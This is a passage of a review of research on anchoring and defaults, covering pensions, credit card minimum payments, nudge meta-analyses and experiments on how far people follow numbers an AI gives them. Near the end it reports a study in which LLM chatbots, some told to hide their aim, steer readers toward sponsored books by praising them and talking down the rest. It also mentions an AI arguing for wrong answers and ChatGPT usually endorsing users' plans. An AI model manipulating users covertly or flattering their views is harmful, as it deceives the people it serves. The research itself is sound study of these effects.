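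The figures of 2.9% and 1.4% also come from the paydays when the gaps were widest. Averaged over several months, the 1% anchor lowered contributions by 0.8% of income both before and after the bonus, though the result after the bonus narrowly missed statistical significance. Because testing so many sentences and paydays could produce chance findings, the researchers tested 30 of the effects together and rejected the hypothesis that all of them were zero (p = 0.021). At least some of the sentences therefore probably worked, but the test doesn't show which. The delay is also hard to explain. One suggestion is that employees went back to the email weeks later for the instructions and read the number again.

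These employees were well paid and highly educated, and they could change their rate online. Choi and colleagues compare their results with an experiment at the University of Minnesota, in which some employees saw projections for extra contributions of up to $250 per pay period and others for up to $500. Six months later, the second group was contributing an additional 0.2% of income compared with the first. The Minnesota employees had to post a paper form to make a change, and most already had a compulsory pension, so a small effect isn't surprising. Even 0.2% is not trivial for retirement policy. At one manufacturing firm, raising the employer's matching contribution from 25% to 150% had increased employees' contributions by only 0.2% to 0.3% of income.

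### Credit card minimum payments

Monthly credit card bills show a low minimum payment, which in the UK is typically the month's interest and fees plus 1% of the balance. About a quarter of UK payments are at or near this minimum. Paying so little adds interest by prolonging the debt. A debt of £1,000 at 18.9% interest takes 18 and a half years to clear at the minimum, but about five years at a fixed £25 a month.

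Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea of nudges, suggested in 2008 that the minimum payment on a credit card bill acts as an anchor. Neil Stewart tested this in 2009 by asking people how much of an imaginary bill they would pay, and they offered considerably more when the bill did not mention a minimum. Adams, Guttman-Kenney and colleagues repeated the test for the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator, in *Increasing credit card payments using choice architecture* (2018). They showed 699 people a bill for £977.17, either with a minimum payment of £23.97 or with no minimum. The average payment was £447 with the minimum and £535 without it, and the confidence interval for the difference ran from about £26 to £150.

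There was some reason to think this would carry over to real bills. *Weighing Anchor on Credit Card Debt* (2023) linked people's answers about an imaginary bill to their real card payments and found the two were closely related. In that experiment, hiding the minimum payment mostly affected people not in financial distress, who presumably could have paid more.

Payment records also suggest that automatic minimum payments can be harmful. In *Default Effects of Credit Card Minimum Payments*, Sakaguchi, Stewart and colleagues (2021) studied UK cardholders who set up an automatic payment of the minimum. These cardholders almost stopped missing payments, but their total payments fell by about 40% because they no longer made occasional large payments. The researchers attributed about 8% of all credit card interest to this effect. They compared these cardholders with similar ones who had not switched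 to automatic payments, but people chose for themselves whether to switch, and some may have done so because they were already running short of money.

In *The Semblance of Success in Nudging Consumers to Pay Down Credit Card Debt*, Guttman-Kenney, Adams and colleagues (2024) report a randomised trial covering 40,708 new UK credit cards whose holders had chosen to set up automatic payments. Half saw the usual options of paying the full balance, a fixed amount or the minimum. The other half did not see the minimum option, though they could get the same result by entering a very small fixed amount or phoning the lender.

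The change altered how people paid but had no clear effect on their debt. The share of people with an automatic minimum payment fell from 36.9% to 9.6%, and most of the difference went to fixed payments. After seven statements, 23% fewer people were paying exactly the minimum. From the change in payment types alone, the researchers would have expected debt to fall by about 4.5%, or nearly £90 on the average card. The estimated effect was a rise of £4, with a confidence interval from a fall of £30 to a rise of £38.

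People had undone the change in several small ways. Many chose a fixed payment barely above the minimum, and the minimum rose above it as their balance grew. Some never finished setting up automatic payments, and missed payments rose slightly. Others paid more automatically but less by hand. Guttman-Kenney and colleagues think the underlying reason is a lack of cash. For the 9% of cardholders whose bank accounts they could see, they looked up the lowest balance in the 90 days before the card was opened. Half had effectively reached zero, and 84% had dropped to £500 or less. A single day's balance would have hidden this, because many accounts hold more money just after payday. But a lack of cash can't be the full explanation, because the trial found no reliable fall in debt among people with more cash either.

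That trial did not settle whether the minimum anchors people who decide each month how much to pay. *Targeting Higher Credit Card Payments* (Guttman-Kenney, 2025) tested this with 6,714 customers of an American lender. The lender's app normally offered buttons for the current balance, the statement balance, half the statement balance and the minimum, and a box for any other amount. The test removed the minimum button for one group and both the minimum and 50% buttons for another.

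In an earlier experiment with imaginary bills, hiding the minimum raised payments by 12.4% of the balance. In the app, after six statements, the estimated effects were −1.3 percentage points for the first group and −0.5 for the second, and the confidence intervals rule out a rise of more than about 2 points. People became about a quarter less likely to pay exactly the minimum, but many seem to have just rounded up, since payments up to one dollar above it became more common.

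Guttman-Kenney concludes that the minimum payment is a target people try to reach, not an anchor that lowers their payments. An anchor should leave payments scattered on both sides of it, but nearly all the payments closest to the minimum were at or above it. Records of what people tapped in the app also support this conclusion. Without the minimum button, customers more often started by entering less than the minimum. After a warning showed them the minimum, most of them raised their payment to that amount or slightly more.

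The unchanged payments are better evidence for this conclusion than the pattern around the minimum. Paying less than the minimum brings a late fee, so people would avoid paying just below it even if the minimum also led them to pay less than they otherwise would. Some customers may also have entered a tiny sum because they had worked out that doing so would reveal the minimum, so their first entry may not show what they wanted to pay. Because of the warning, the experiment never fully hid the minimum. The cards had unusually low limits, about $290 on average, and only 4% of customers had kept at least $1,001 in cash throughout the previous 90 days. The minimum might still reduce payments by wealthier people with larger debts, but so far the evidence for that comes mainly from hypothetical bills, which people don't have to weigh against real expenses such as rent.

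### Automatic enrolment in pensions

The best-known success of defaults is in workplace pensions. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2001) studied a large American company that switched from requiring employees to sign up for its retirement plan to enrolling them unless they opted out. The plan's financial terms stayed the same. Participation among new employees more than doubled, according to Chicago Booth's *Savings in America*. Many also kept the preset contribution rate and investment fund, a combination few earlier employees had chosen. Madrian and Shea attributed this partly to inertia and partly to employees reading the default as investment advice.

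A randomised experiment has produced a similar result, without the risk that employees from before and after a rule change differ in other ways. In *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018) randomly assigned employees in Afghanistan to different versions of a savings account linked to their salary. Enrolling people by default raised participation by 40 percentage points, about as much as adding 50% to whatever they saved. The researchers attributed most of the effect to the mental effort of comparing savings plans and to present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to immediate costs and benefits.

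Participation is an incomplete measure of a pension default's effect, because the purpose of a pension is to provide money in old age. Much of the early gap in participation between automatically enrolled employees and others closes over time, because people who have to sign up often do so later. NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* reproduces figures in which about 55% of employees without automatic enrolment had joined by their second month and about 80% by their twentieth.

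*Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (Choukhmane, 2025) found the same pattern in contributions, using data from more than 100 American plans and a representative group of people in the UK. Automatic enrolment had a clear effect after 12 months, but by 36 months the average increase in savings was modest. It did make savings more equal. Choukhmane's model of saving over a lifetime could explain people's behaviour with a cost of about $250 for switching away from a default, where earlier studies had estimated thousands. People who can make up for saving nothing now by saving more next year lose little by leaving a default alone, so even a small hassle is enough to stop them changing it.

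In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) tried to account for everything that happens to the money employees save. They studied nine American firms that had introduced automatic enrolment, automatic escalation (a contribution rate that rises each year unless the employee objects), or both. They compared 62,430 employees who joined in the year after their firm made the change with 55,937 who joined in the year before.

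The researchers estimated that the policies raised saving by an average of 2.6% of income when they used the method early research would suggest. The estimate fell to 0.6% when they included what happened later. On a salary of 50,000, the increase in saving would be 300 a year instead of 1,300.

Four things account for most of the drop. Employees who weren't automatically enrolled raised their own contributions over time and partly caught up. Many employees also refused the automatic increases. In a larger set of 21 firms, 43% of employees accepted the first increase and 29% the third, compared with about 85% in earlier research. Many people left their jobs before they had earned the right to keep their employer's contributions. When people left, they withdrew 42% of the money in their accounts, often including savings that the default had created.

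Nine firms is a small sample, and the American system makes it unusually easy to take pension money out when changing jobs. When Choi and colleagues assumed the higher acceptance rates seen at a large pension provider, the estimate for firms with automatic escalation rose by only 0.4% of income. They also measured only retirement accounts. In a review of this research, Reuter notes that people finance some of the extra saving by borrowing, which would make the effect on their total wealth even smaller.

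### House prices

Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale's *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate* (1987) is the classic study of anchoring on a price. Estate agents and business students in Arizona toured a real house and received a packet of information about it, in which the researchers varied the asking price. For one house, the asking price ranged from $65,900 to $83,900, and the agents' average valuations from about $67,800 to $75,200. That gives an anchoring index of 0.41 for the agents, compared with 0.48 for the students. In this test, professional experience did little to reduce anchoring.

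But an asking price is also evidence, since sellers know things about their house that a visitor can't see. The experiment can't show how much of the agents' reliance on it was a mistake. It also didn't include a sale, where the price would depend on the buyer's budget, the mortgage lender and other offers as well as the agent's valuation.

Automated home valuations are probably the closest older parallel to an AI assistant that suggests a number. Property websites such as Zillow publish computer estimates of sale prices, which buyers and sellers can both see before they negotiate. It is hard to tell how much these estimates change prices. If a website values a flat at 310,000 and it sells for that amount, the estimate may have anchored the buyer or may just have been accurate. Some algorithms also use the asking price, so the estimate can reflect the seller's opinion as well as influence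 it.

A convincing test would need something that changed the estimates but not the homes. An algorithm update might do this if it raised the estimates for some flats and left similar ones alone. If the first group then sold for more, the estimates would have influenced the price, though buyers might still have been sensible to trust them. Estimates also carry a greater risk of feedback than printed asking prices do. If an estimate that is too high raises the price of one flat, that sale becomes data for valuing the flat next door, and the original error starts to look like the market price.

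### What the averages say

Averages across many studies show larger effects than the best field trials do, partly because of which studies get published. Schley and Weingarten found that anchors have a large average effect on people's answers, but the credit card trials show that an answer about money may be a poor predictor of a later bank balance.

The evidence on nudges is more disputed. In 2022, Stephanie Mertens and colleagues pooled more than 200 publications and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, with larger effects for defaults and other changes to the structure of a choice. They also found signs of publication bias. Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data that year and corrected for the bias in a different way. Their average was 0.04, which was statistically compatible with no effect.

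The two teams disagree mainly about unpublished studies. Small studies tend to report larger effects than big ones. If that is because small studies with disappointing results go unpublished, the true average is much lower than the published one. But researchers running a small study may also choose a stronger nudge or more receptive people, and then the large effects would be real. A correction based only on published results can't fully separate these explanations. An average near zero would also hide a lot of variety, since the data ranged from default pension plans to reminder letters.

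Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos avoided much of this problem by obtaining all the trials that specialist "nudge units" had run, published or not. Guttman-Kenney and colleagues report that the average nudge in academic journals changed behaviour by 8.7 percentage points, an increase of about a third, while the average in the nudge units' trials was 1.4 points, or 8%. The nudge units often tested different interventions from the academics, so selective publication doesn't explain the whole gap. An effect of 1.4 points is still well above zero, and is probably a better guide than either extreme to what an ordinary nudge does at scale.

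Published studies of defaults agree more on the direction of the effect than on its size. Sakaguchi and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 58 studies in which more than 45 found positive effects and only four found negative ones, but the effects varied widely in size.

### When the effects are large, small or absent

The biggest effects appear when people can get the outcome by doing nothing. Shortly after the deadline for opting out of automatic enrolment, between 68% and 86% of new employees are at the default contribution rate, according to earlier research cited by Choi and colleagues. In their own experiment, the email that suggested a 1% increase raised the share of people who made exactly that increase from only about 1.6% to 3.1%. By this measure, a default is far stronger than a suggestion, although the suggestion changed average saving about as much as some pension defaults did.

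Effects shrink when researchers measure later and broader outcomes. Hiding the automatic minimum payment had a very large effect on which option people picked, a moderate effect on how many paid the minimum, and no detectable effect on debt. A second lender in that trial pulled out after a week because the effect on people's choices looked so large. Most research would miss this drop-off. Guttman-Kenney and colleagues cite a review of 174 papers on nudges, of which 17 examined long-term effects and 12 examined outcomes that could offset the benefit.

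What people can afford also limits the effect of a higher number. Someone whose account reaches zero every month can't pay much more, whatever they would have offered in a survey. But people are more likely to accept a number when refusing it costs them money. In the UK, the minimum default pension contribution rose in steps from 2% to 8% of pay without a significant rise in the share of people opting out. Anyone who opted out would have lost an employer contribution that rose from 1% to 3% over the same period, so many may have stayed in to keep that money.

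The same number can also raise some people's choices and lower others', depending on what they would otherwise have chosen. Automatic enrolment raises the savings of people who would have saved nothing, but it can lower the savings of people who would have chosen a higher rate. The 50% button in the American credit card app had a similar effect. Guttman-Kenney compared customers who had the button with customers who had neither it nor the minimum-payment option. The button made people more likely to pay half their balance, including some who would otherwise have paid slightly less. But for the first few months it also made people less likely to pay in full. Overall payments did not rise.

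## How far do people move toward a number an AI gives them?

In experiments where people make an estimate, see an AI's number and then estimate again, they often move about halfway toward it. That is more than the roughly 30% people typically move toward advice in general, though the extra movement isn't necessarily a mistake. Results from other kinds of experiment range from no detectable effect to almost complete adoption of the AI's answer.

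### Experts estimating tumour cells

Pathologists often estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells. If a sample contains too few tumour cells, a genetic test on it can miss a mutation, and the patient may get the wrong treatment. Counting the cells takes too long for routine work, so pathologists judge by eye and often disagree. Rosbach and colleagues used this task to test how much an AI's number influences experts.

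Nearly all of the study's 28 participants were pathologists, and more than half had over 15 years' experience. Each participant estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images alone, then repeated the task with the same images two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. A ten-second countdown ran for half of the images in each round. The AI was a working image-recognition system that was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

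Overall, the experts were more accurate with the AI. Their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. On average, they moved about halfway to the AI's number (a mean normalised weight of 0.51). The mean weight was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a small but statistically significant difference.

To look for harm, the researchers checked whether each estimate was on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 judgements made with AI, an expert switched to the AI's side of that line. The switch corrected an error in 29 cases and introduced one in 38, or 7% of all judgements made with AI. That total includes judgements where the AI was right, so the risk was higher than 7% when it was wrong.

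The experts' estimates therefore got closer to the truth on average, even though the switches toward the AI did slightly more harm than good. Suppose 26% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, an expert first says 31%, and the AI says 17%. If she moves halfway to the AI's number, her estimate becomes 24%. Her error shrinks from 5 points to 2, but she now wrongly believes the sample is below the minimum.

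Harmful switches were no more common under time pressure, with 19 in each condition. In those cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but 19 cases per condition are too few to say much about why.

### Is a weight of one half too much?

Rosbach and colleagues describe the experts' movement toward the AI's number as anchoring, but how much weight the experts should have given that number depends on how accurate the AI was compared with them. The AI's number was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate in 297 cases and further away in 234. By that rough measure, the two were about equally accurate, so giving the AI's number a weight near one half was about right.

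It is also unclear how much of the 0.51 the AI caused, because the normalised measure counts ordinary inconsistency as movement toward the advice. The researchers also ran a regression, which avoids that problem. It predicted each final estimate from the expert's first estimate, with a weight of 0.55, and the AI's number, with a weight of 0.44.

But a regression can also overstate the AI's influence. Suppose an expert ignored the AI. Her second estimate would still tend to be close to the AI's number, because both depend on what is in the image. If the images varied widely, her errors in the two rounds were unrelated, and the AI was as accurate as she was, the regression would give the AI a weight of about 0.5. People often misread the same image in the same way twice, so the distortion was probably smaller. A group that did both rounds without AI would have shown how large it was, but the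 experiment didn't include one.

The same problem affects the most encouraging result. When the AI's estimate was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, its weight in the regression was 0.74, compared with 0.30 when it was further away. This suggests that experts could partly tell good advice from bad. But an expert whose first estimate was badly wrong would probably have improved on a second look without the AI, and that would also have brought her closer to a good AI estimate. Rosbach and colleagues interpret the 0.30 as a sign that experts could not fully disregard poor advice, but the experts did not know which advice was poor, so even an ideal user would have given it some weight.

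More experienced participants relied on the AI less. Each step up a four-level scale of experience was associated with a drop of 0.06 in the normalised weight they gave its advice. This could protect them from bad advice or lead them to underuse good advice, and the average doesn't show which.

Other studies have found similar weights. Rosbach and colleagues cite an average of about 0.54 for family doctors using an algorithm to assess cancer risk, and about 0.45 from experiments on algorithmic advice more generally.

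People may also consult more than one AI. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, asked 69 people to make forecasts about city services, gave them numerical advice and then asked for a final forecast. In some rounds, participants saw two numbers, one labelled as from an organisation's AI and the other as from a personal AI assistant. In those rounds, they gave their own first forecast only about a third of the weight in their final one. If Ines thinks she should save 10%, two assistants both say 6%, and she gives her own view a third of the weight, she ends up at about 7.3%. A second assistant is useful if it makes different mistakes from the first, but if both have learned the same rule of thumb, she has given two thirds of the weight to what is really one opinion.

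### Checking answers the AI has already filled in

People increasingly work as reviewers of AI output, accepting or changing the answer the AI proposes. Accepting is usually less work, which is one reason people keep defaults.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested how much the extra work of correcting a figure matters. They asked 2,784 online workers in the US to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each of ten screens showed a table and a figure "according to the AI", though the researchers had chosen the figures. Some participants only had to mark each figure as right or wrong, while others also had to correct any they marked as wrong.

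The people who had to enter a correct value rejected significantly fewer figures. They accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer right ones. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% in the other group, and the difference disappeared in a regression that controlled for participants' characteristics. The extra work made people more willing to accept the AI's answers but did not reduce their overall accuracy. In a task where missing an error is much worse than raising a false alarm, the same change in behaviour would be harmful.

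Most participants were clearly doing more than agreeing with the AI. The researchers scored only the last seven tables, and the AI's figure was wrong for four of them. Someone who accepted every figure would have scored 43%, and someone who rejected every figure would have scored 57%. Whether people caught an error depended mainly on what they needed to know to spot it. They caught 82% of figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or emissions category, but only 31% of errors that involved the reporting rules.

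Beck and colleagues also tested whether first impressions of the AI would last. The first three figures were all right for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half, but this made no clear difference to how they handled the rest. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants didn't help. Among the 1,230 participants who had answered a survey about AI beforehand, those with more favourable views let more errors through and were less accurate. Their attitudes weren't randomly assigned, though, so something else about these people could explain the difference.

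Everyone in that experiment saw the AI's figures, so it can't show what people would have answered without them. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) included a group that worked without AI help. Its 410 participants read excerpts from community discussions and chose which theme labels applied to each. The main experiment used 200 excerpts about health and vaccination in New York and 20 possible labels. Five people read each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

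People chose GPT-4's labels far more often when they could see them. When people worked without GPT-4's suggestions, a majority chose 40% of the labels it had picked. When they saw the suggestions, that share rose to 81–87%, depending on how the screen displayed them. The share that all five people chose rose from 8% to 38% when the interface highlighted GPT-4's labels in advance, and by somewhat less when it only listed them below the excerpt.

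This changed what a researcher would conclude from the discussions. In the labels from people working alone, "basing decisions on data" was the rarest personal reason for getting vaccinated, with four mentions. In the labels from people who saw GPT-4's suggestions, it had 19 mentions and tied for second most common. GPT-4 also appeared much more accurate when tested against the labels it had influenced, because this partly compared the model with its own suggestions. Its average F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, was 0.79 against those labels and 0.47 against the labels from people working alone.

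These numbers measure influence, some of which may have improved people's answers. People working alone often disagreed about which themes applied, and with 20 labels to consider, it is easy to overlook one that fits. GPT-4's suggestions may have helped them notice it, but Schroeder and colleagues had no expert answers to check against. People also took longer with GPT-4's help, at least 66 seconds per excerpt compared with 54 on their own, though some of the increase probably came from an extra question about whether the suggestions were useful.

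### A donation experiment that found no effect

The main evidence against a strong influence is Maier and colleagues' experiment on splitting a £97 prize with a charity. Average donations did not differ significantly between people who had discussed the decision with ChatGPT, with another participant or with nobody.

ChatGPT had plenty of opportunity to influence the people it advised. It wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 for human advisers, and was much more likely to give reasons for its recommendations. It named an amount in 63.9% of conversations, and human advisers did so in 33.3%. The amounts they named were almost identical on average, at £36.7 for ChatGPT and £35.9 for human advisers.

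But those suggestions were also close to the £30.4 that people gave on average without advice. If everyone who heard a figure from ChatGPT would otherwise have given £30.4 and moved halfway toward £36.7, the average donation in the whole ChatGPT group would rise by 0.639 × 0.5 × £6.3, or about £2. The experiment could easily have missed an effect of that size, because the margin of error on the difference between this group and the group without advice was almost £6 either way. The ChatGPT group actually gave £4.6 less. If the suggested figures did pull donations up, chance or something else in the conversations outweighed them.

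The averages could also understate how much individuals changed. For example, one person might plan to give £10 and another £60. If an assistant suggests £35 to both and each moves halfway, they give £22.50 and £47.50. The average is still £35, but each person has changed their gift by £12.50.

That kind of anchoring would still be detectable, because it brings people's answers closer together. The published confidence intervals imply that the standard deviation of donations was about £24 in all three groups. If 63.9% of the ChatGPT group had moved halfway toward a single figure, that group's standard deviation would have fallen to about £17. So ChatGPT probably didn't pull people strongly toward one common amount.

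ChatGPT may still have moved people toward different amounts, because its suggestions varied widely. Many participants told their adviser what they were planning. ChatGPT explicitly or implicitly endorsed the participant's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and never openly challenged it. If Paul says he is thinking of giving £20 and the assistant bases its suggestion of £25 on that figure, he can adopt the suggestion completely and still change his donation by only £5.

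This could also explain why the model gave away all £97 when Maier and colleagues asked it to make the decision itself, even with the instructions it had received as an adviser. If it had recommended £97 as often as it named a figure in the real conversations, and people had moved halfway toward that figure, average donations would have risen by about £21, which the experiment would easily have detected. People might well have given such an extreme suggestion less weight, but the calculation shows how much the null result depends on the modest figures ChatGPT suggested.

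Maier and colleagues tested whether larger suggestions went with larger changes of mind and found no reliable relationship. However, they measured only the size of each change, so a rise of £10 and a fall of £10 counted as the same. To find out whether individuals anchored, researchers would need to compare each person's change with the direction of the suggestion they received.

### When AI help weakens another anchor

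An AI's number can also reduce the influence of an earlier one. *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), from the Behavioural Insights Team, a British consultancy, reports an experiment with 3,793 adults in the UK and US. Each participant saw either 100 or 50,000 and was told the number was random. They judged whether the number of babies born in the US each day was above or below it, then estimated the true number, which is about 9,900.

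One group had no help, and another could click to chat with an assistant based on Google's Gemini. A third group had to send the assistant at least one message before answering. A fourth had to do the same, but its assistant had instructions to ask questions that encouraged reflection instead of giving answers.

Without AI, the median estimate was about 24,000 higher after the high anchor than after the low one. In the group that had to consult the ordinary assistant, the gap was about 2,000. Dividing each gap by the 49,900 difference between the anchors gives an anchoring index of 0.48 without AI and 0.04 with it. A regression that adjusted for age, income and other characteristics gave indices of 0.47 and 0.02. In the group that could choose whether to click, the index was 0.19.

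Uneven dropout makes these results less certain. In the group without AI, 94% of the people who started the study finished it, compared with only 70% in the group that had to consult the ordinary assistant, probably because its replies took up to ten seconds. The people who finished also differed from those who left. For example, they were younger on average. BIT calculated that if the missing people had given the answers least favorable to the findings, some of the anchoring results could shrink substantially or reverse.

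That worst case is unlikely for the ordinary assistant. To lower its anchoring index, dropout would have had to remove mostly people with low estimates after the low anchor and mostly people with high estimates after the high anchor. More people left the reflective assistant's group, where only 65% finished, yet its index was still about 0.39. If dropout were the main cause, the index should have fallen in that group too.

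The random number kept most of its influence on people who used the reflective assistant, which encouraged them to think about the question without telling them the answer. The ordinary assistant, by contrast, could give its best guess. With its help, the typical estimate in BIT's regression rose from about 600 to about 8,800 after the low anchor and fell from about 24,200 to about 9,700 after the high anchor. Both groups ended up close to the true figure, so they had probably adopted the assistant's number.

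It is debatable whether this removes an anchor or replaces it with a better one. People who ask an AI that knows the number of births learn a fact, much as they would from an encyclopedia. But the result doesn't show that they had become harder to anchor. If the assistant had confidently answered 20,000, both groups might have ended up near 20,000, wrong by about 10,000. The anchoring index would still have been close to zero, because it only compares the groups with each other.

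### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in several ways at once, so no single factor can account for the range of results.

| Study | Task | Participants | Quality of AI advice | Own answer before advice? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosbach and colleagues | Estimate tumour cells | Pathology experts | Mixed | Yes, two weeks earlier | Normalised weight of 0.51 |
| Beck and colleagues | Check emissions figures | Online workers | Wrong on 4 of 7 scored tables | No | Extra work led to fewer corrections |
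| Schroeder and colleagues | Label conversations | Online workers | No agreed answer | No | Majority agreement with GPT-4 rose from 40% to 81–87% |
| Maier and colleagues | Divide £97 | Online participants | No correct answer | Yes | No significant difference in average donations |
| BIT | Estimate daily births | General public | Probably accurate | No | Anchoring index fell from 0.48 to 0.04 |

How far people move seems to depend heavily on the type of task. Most people have little idea how many babies are born each day and no reason to prefer one answer, so they lose nothing by accepting the AI's. How they split a prize with a charity depends on how much they want the money and how much they care about the charity, which they know better than any assistant does. Choosing a savings rate involves both facts and preferences. A saver might reasonably accept an assistant's estimate of what a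 pension will pay out, but only the saver can decide how much spending to give up for it.

The effect of stakes is harder to assess because none of these studies compared the same advice at low and high stakes. Only the donation experiment put participants' own potential winnings at risk. It found no clear effect, but it differed from the others in most other ways too. The pathologists' estimates affected no patients, and the bonus for accuracy in the emissions experiment made no difference.

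Expertise might help people resist bad advice by giving them a better answer of their own, and the more experienced pathologists did rely on the AI less. It might also help people spot errors, since those in the emissions experiment mostly missed the errors they lacked the knowledge to recognise. But no experiment here gave experts and novices the same task.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether the quality of an AI's advice affects how often people follow it. Participants answered two-option questions, mostly about physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with an AI. In the first four conversations, the researchers instructed the AI to argue for the right answer every time (the helpful AI), half of the time, or never (the unhelpful AI). When participants learned the correct answer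 after each conversation, they went along with the helpful AI 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the rates were 38% and 48%, which did not reliably differ.

Even feedback did not fully protect people. In the first of Jones and colleagues' four experiments, some participants learned after each of four conversations that the AI had given them a wrong answer. It still persuaded 61% of them in the fifth, on a question they had been unsure of. For many real decisions, feedback arrives too late to be useful. Paul will not know for decades whether 12% was a good savings rate, and even then he won't be able to tell how much of the result was due to the markets.

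The effect of answering first is also uncertain. The two largest shifts in the table, in the labelling and birth-estimate experiments, came from people who had not committed to an answer before they saw the AI's. But none of these experiments randomly varied whether people answered first. If answering first reduces the shift, studies that measure the weight of advice could understate an assistant's everyday influence, because people often ask an assistant for a number before thinking of one themselves.

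## Do people choose the option an assistant lists first or promotes?

When people ask an assistant for a novel, an index fund or a cheap T-shirt, it offers several options. It can favour one by listing it first (ordering) or by giving reasons to choose it (argued persuasion). If the options have prices, the first one may also act as an anchor. One reply can do all of this, but in an e-book experiment that separated ordering from persuasion, being listed first mattered much less than what the chatbot wrote about the book.

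### Sponsored books

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* reports the experiment, which Francesco Salvi, Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro ran in January and February 2026. Their 2,012 participants, all regular e-book readers in the US, each chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 popular titles and expected to receive it. A computer randomly picked a fifth of the books each person saw to be sponsored, so sponsored books were no better or worse than the others on average. If promoting them had no effect, people would have chosen one about 20% of the time.

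One group used an ordinary search page, which showed ten books at a time with two sponsored ones at the top. Everyone else talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading LLMs. For each request, the chatbot found five matching books and showed them in a swipeable row. In the simplest version, the sponsored book came first and all five had their normal catalogue descriptions. In the active persuasion version, the chatbot wrote its own description of every book and was instructed to push people strongly toward the sponsored one. Another version combined active persuasion with an advance warning and a "Sponsored" label on the promoted books. In a concealed version, the chatbot had to persuade people without their noticing.

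| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Reported noticing bias | Change in share keeping their book after learning the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the search page | 22.4% | 11.7% | −1.2 points |
| First in the chatbot's row | 26.8% | 10.7% | −3.2 points |
| Active persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | −5.2 points |
| Active persuasion with warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | −5.0 points |
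| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | −5.2 points |

The sponsored book's 22.4% share on the search page is statistically indistinguishable from the 20% expected by chance. Coming first in the chatbot's row probably helped a little, since 26.8% is reliably above 20%, though not reliably above the search page's share. When the chatbot also argued for the sponsored book, the share rose by another 34 percentage points. The book was generally still listed first, so this increase came from the chatbot's argument. Position accounts for about a sixth of the total increase above 20%.

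Position would have mattered much more if everyone had stopped at the first book that seemed good enough. All five books were the catalogue's closest matches to the request, so most people would have taken the first one. Evidently most of them kept looking. Swiping through five covers takes a few seconds, and people who read for pleasure may enjoy choosing. Someone facing 40 hotels might well stop sooner, so the experiment shows only that position had a small effect on a short, easily browsed list of novels.

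Salvi and colleagues used three other LLMs to classify the chatbot's book descriptions, after checking the method against human judgements. Superlatives and emotional language appeared 96 percentage points more often in descriptions of sponsored books than in those of other books. The chatbot also linked sponsored books to the reader's own tastes 65 points more often, and wrote 67 more words about them on average. Outright false claims were rare.

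The chatbot also talked down the other books. The share of unsponsored descriptions with warnings or lukewarm remarks was 55 percentage points higher, and the share that were flat and minimal was 42 points higher. For example, it might describe a sponsored mystery as perfect for fans of the reader's favourite author, and the next as "a decent mystery, though it starts slowly". Readers were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot did more of this, and the link was stronger than for any kind of praise. But the models adapted their tactics to each reader, so some readers may have prompted more persuasion because they were already interested.

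When the chatbot had to hide its persuasion, it described the books more evenly. Sponsored books got only 29 extra words, and flat descriptions of the others were only 8 points more common. People chose sponsored books about 20 points less often than under active persuasion, but still 14 points more often than when the chatbot only placed them first. The five LLMs did not differ significantly in any version, so the result does not seem to depend on one company's model.

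### What the readers noticed

In an earlier experiment, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues found that a chatbot could persuade shoppers without their detecting it (*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, 2024). In the e-book experiment, only 22.3% of people who faced active persuasion said they had noticed any bias. Those who did were usually right about which books the chatbot had favoured. When the researchers changed only the position of the books, about 11% of people reported bias, and most of the books they named were not sponsored.

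The survey may have understated how much people knew, though. Everyone in the labelled group had read a warning that the chatbot would promote certain products, and those products were then marked "Sponsored". Yet 60% of the group said they had noticed no bias. Some must have overlooked the labels, but others probably saw them and didn't count a labelled advertisement as bias. People in the other groups may also have recognised a sales pitch without calling it biased.

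People chose sponsored books 5.7 percentage points less often when labels and a warning accompanied the active persuasion, but that difference could be due to chance (the confidence interval runs from a fall of about 15 points to a rise of about 4). The labels may have helped, but more than half of the people who saw them still chose a sponsored book. One likely reason is that each label marks only one book, while the persuasion affects the descriptions of all five. A reader who sees "Sponsored" can discount the praise for that book, but she has no cue to discount the faint criticism of an unlabelled one. The chatbots also occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

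When participants could swap their book for $1, between 30% and 39% of each group kept it, with no significant differences between groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as evidence that persuasion had created real conviction, because people who had just gone along with the chatbot should have been more willing to take the money. That interpretation seems too generous. Books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average, and most people in every group gave theirs up for a dollar, so few can have cared much about their choice. People with so little at stake may be unusually easy to steer.

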